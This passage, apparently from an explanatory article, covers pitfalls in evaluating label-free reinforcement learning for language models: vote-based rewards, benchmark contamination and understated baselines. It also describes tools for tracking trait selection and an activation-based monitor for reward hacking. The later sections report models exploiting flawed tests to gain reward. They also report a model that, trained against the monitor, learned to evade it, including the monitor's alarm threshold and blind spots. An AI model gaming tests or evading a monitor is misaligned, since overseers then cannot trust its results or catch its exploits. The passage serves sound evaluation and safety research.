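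Suppose MATH-500 accuracy rises by 20 points with gold rewards, 18 with votes and 15 with shuffled votes. The gain from votes is 90% of the gain from gold rewards, but only three of its 18 points depend on which responses got the reward, compared with five of the 20 for gold.

Contaminated benchmarks can mislead in a similar way. If a test's questions and answers appeared in the pre-training data, a model may have partly memorised them, and training that makes its outputs more consistent will make it recall them more reliably. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40% of a test but produces them only half the time. If training raises that to 90%, the total score rises by 16 points with no improvement on the other problems. Contamination can also hide a failure, because the model may still recall memorised answers while it gets worse at new problems.

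Researchers can check for memorization by giving the model the first half of each question before reinforcement learning and seeing whether it reproduces the second half word for word. They can also change the numbers in each problem. If accuracy on the originals rises during training but accuracy on the altered versions does not, the model is probably remembering answers. The safest test is to use new problems, such as those from AIME 2025. That exam took place after the Qwen2.5 models were released, so it cannot have been in their pre-training data, though its 30 problems are too few to detect a small change.

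Underestimating the starting score also exaggerates gains, and Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that papers have reported baselines that were too low. Evaluators should therefore test the untrained model with several prompts, including one with worked examples, and give credit for correct answers in any format.

### Tools for tracking behaviour between checkpoints

Accuracy curves show when a model gets worse but not which traits training is selecting for. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

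Suppose, for example, that a third of the rollouts in a batch are short, with an average advantage of +0.2, and the rest are long, with an average advantage of −0.1. The reward then directly favours short responses. If the two averages are equal but responses keep getting shorter, something else must be the cause, perhaps another trait that short responses share. The same comparison needs no labels and would also work for assurances of correctness, repeated phrases or a frequent final answer.

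Apollo Research reports that it verified the framework across reinforcement learning pipelines. That is not in itself evidence about label-free rewards, where the pressure on a trait can change as the trait spreads. For example, a majority vote may penalise an answer while it is rare and reward it once it is common.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, take a different approach and look for signs of hacking inside the network. They prepare the monitor before the model has learned to hack:

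1. A separate language model writes examples in which a programmer exploits a flaw in the tests, considers doing so but solves the problem honestly, or never considers it.
2. The untrained model reads these texts, and the researchers record its hidden states at one layer.
3. A small network compresses the hidden states up to each token into a short vector. It learns to make the next vector predictable from the current one and to mark the passages that commit to an exploit.
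4. The researchers freeze the monitor and apply it to the model after reinforcement learning.

They tested it on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, after 360 steps of training in a programming environment with known flaws. Given one hacking token and one ordinary token, the monitor scored the hacking token higher 99.5% of the time. It raised an alarm when at least 20 tokens in a response scored above 0.7. On 553 responses, this rule caught every hack and produced 14 false alarms, though ten of those 14 responses contained passages related to hacking.

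Hidden tests supplied the reward, so this was not label-free training. The researchers also knew in advance which exploits to describe. For a majority-vote run, they would have to write examples of constant answers, padding and unsupported conclusions, and the model might find some other exploit. The 20-token rule would work poorly for some failures, such as correct working followed by a wrong final answer of 0, where there may be only one or two suspicious tokens.

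Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used the monitor to guide training. Subtracting reward from flagged responses kept hacking near zero for 720 steps with three seeds, and the model solved more problems without hacking than it did when trained without the monitor. A simple linear probe guided training about as well, although it was worse at detecting hacking. Both results come from a single model and environment.

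In another version of the experiment, the model was trained directly to lower the monitor's score, and by step 720 known examples of hacking no longer set off the original alarm. An evaluation should therefore keep at least one monitor out of training, and run every checkpoint on the same known examples of failure to check that the monitor still detects them.
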